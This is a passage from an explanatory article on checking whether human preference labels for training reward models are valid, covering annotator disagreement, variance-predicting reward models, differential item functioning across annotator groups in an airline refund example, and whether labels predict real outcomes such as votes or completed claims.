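| Amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
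| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One output complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in the outputs | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste, not annotation error, but their evidence is suggestive at best. The coders inferred the causes of disagreement from the outputs, and two outputs can differ in length without that difference causing the disagreement. The coders also agreed only moderately with one another (kappa of about 0.59).

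Ordinary inconsistency produces disputes too. The three-day repeats gave an estimate that each label matches the annotator's own preference 80% of the time. At that rate, four annotators who share the same preference will split on 59% of pairs. To show that a dispute reflects taste, a developer needs the same annotators to judge the pair again and stay on the same sides.

Standard reward models don't separate disputed pairs from agreed ones. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry models on MultiPref and recorded the average probability each model assigned to the output it scored higher.

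| Training labels | Pairs annotators agreed on | Disputed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label for each pair | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Every annotator's label | 0.67 | 0.66 |

Including the minority's labels made the model less confident by about the same amount on all examples. A small reward gap identified disputes slightly less well than guessing on both datasets (AUC of 0.44 to 0.49).

A reward model that predicts a mean and a variance for each output worked better. The difference between two rewards then follows a bell curve, and the areas under it give the probability of each answer. In this model, a difference within 0.5 of zero means a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 a slight preference and anything larger a significant preference. A large variance lets the model represent people who strongly favour opposite outputs. The model raised the AUC for detecting disputes to 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58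 on HelpSteer2 without reducing accuracy, but many disputes still go undetected.

The causes of disputes matter more to a developer than their number. Under the airline definition, annotators should ignore length, format and style in most cases, so disputes over these suggest that the guidelines aren't working. In a dataset meant to record personal preferences, the same disputes would be part of what the developer wanted to measure.

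### When groups read the question differently

Measurement invariance is the property that a question measures the same construct in the same way across groups of annotators. For a given difference in helpfulness, the chance of each answer should not depend on the annotator's group:

P(answer | difference in helpfulness, group) = P(answer | difference in helpfulness)

Psychometricians call it differential item functioning when an item works differently for different groups of annotators. To test for it, a developer compares the groups on pairs where the true difference is the same. Otherwise, one group may look different only because it judged harder pairs.

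In the invented results below, former airline staff and frequent passengers judged the same pairs. The person who wrote the definition had already chosen the better output in each pair.

| | Staff | Passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the output with the correct deadline | 90% | 89% |
| Choose the output that includes the next steps | 82% | 80% |
| Choose the refund explanation over the sympathetic output | 84% | 55% |
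| Give the same answer a week later | 88% | 87% |

The groups are about equally good at spotting errors and omissions, and they repeat their answers equally often. They differ only when one of the outputs offers sympathy. With 100 labels per group on such pairs, the 29-point difference has a margin of error of about 12 points, or somewhat more if a few people gave most of the labels.

Many of the passengers probably count reassurance as part of being helpful. Repeat tests don't detect this, as the last row shows. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of three annotators, one who understands "helpful" as informative, one as emotionally supportive and one as actionable. All three may be reporting real, stable preferences, but about different constructs. Besides testing for differential item functioning, they suggest asking annotators how they interpret the criteria, and using factor analysis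 to check whether answers to the same questions are correlated in every group.

The remedy depends on why the groups differ. If they understand the question the same way but want different things, a personalized model may serve both. If they interpret the question differently, the developer should rewrite it. To find out which is the case, the developer could give both groups a worked example in which a sympathetic output loses, then collect new labels. If the passengers' 55% rises to nearly 84%, the original instructions were unclear. If it barely moves, the passengers may be rejecting the definition, and the airline should find out why before training on either group's labels.

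Comparing groups can't reveal a bias that they share. If staff and passengers both favour long outputs, the test will show no difference between them. The test also needs a trustworthy way to match pairs. If a developer matches them using the annotators' own labels, the matching may have the same bias.

Movva and colleagues applied a similar idea to individuals by estimating each feature's effect separately for every annotator. In Community Alignment, annotators preferred bullet points to paragraphs by a wide margin on average, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. The effect of this formatting varied between annotators almost twice as much as the effect of any other feature. In the airline task, a formatting effect would be a failure of invariance, because formatting should rarely matter. The researchers treated it as a matter of taste and used it to personalize predictions, which improved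 slightly.

### Predicting what happens next

Under the airline definition, the more helpful output is the one that leaves a passenger better able to do what they asked about. If the labels measure this, passengers who receive the preferred output should succeed more often than those who receive the other one.

Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real?*, studied a different outcome, the votes that answers receive online. They collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions on Zhihu, Quora and Reddit, and sorted the answers to each question into four levels by votes. They then asked language models to write answers aimed at each level. The models added more claims, evidence and step-by-step reasoning when aiming for higher levels. Among real answers, though, explicit reasoning had a weak negative association with votes, while emotional appeal and memorable expression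 had stronger positive ones.

AI judges were poor at predicting the votes. When four language models ranked real answers to the same question, their average correlations with the vote ranking ranged from −0.13 to 0.18. A predictor trained on the AI-written answers predicted the target level of other AI-written answers with a correlation of 0.95, but its correlation with the votes on real answers was −0.07.

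The study also had 100 people compare AI-written answers with real ones. They judged the real answer more human-like in 93.3% of comparisons, but said they would rather endorse the AI-written answer in 60.4%. This suggests they were not simply endorsing whichever answer seemed more human. However, both questions appeared on the same screen, so one may have influenced the other.

This experiment doesn't show whether people's choices predict votes, because the AI-written answers had no votes from real users. Researchers could test that by showing annotators two real answers to the same question, one with many votes and one with few, and counting how often they choose the one with more. Even then, votes reflect popularity, so a useful explanation of a refund might get few votes because it isn't memorable.

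For the airline, a better outcome to measure is whether passengers complete their refund claims before the deadline. The developer could take labelled pairs in which both outputs are good enough to send and, when a passenger asks the question a pair answers, send one of the two at random. If 400 passengers received the preferred outputs and 400 received the others, the difference in completion rates would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. Without random assignment, passengers with simple cases might receive more of the preferred outputs and complete their claims because their cases were simple.

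If there is no clear difference between how well preferred and rejected outputs do, the labels may still be valid, because leaving out bad outputs also leaves out the largest differences in helpfulness. If preferred outputs do better, the developer should check whether longer outputs do just as well. If so, the airline could have chosen outputs by word count without paying for labels.
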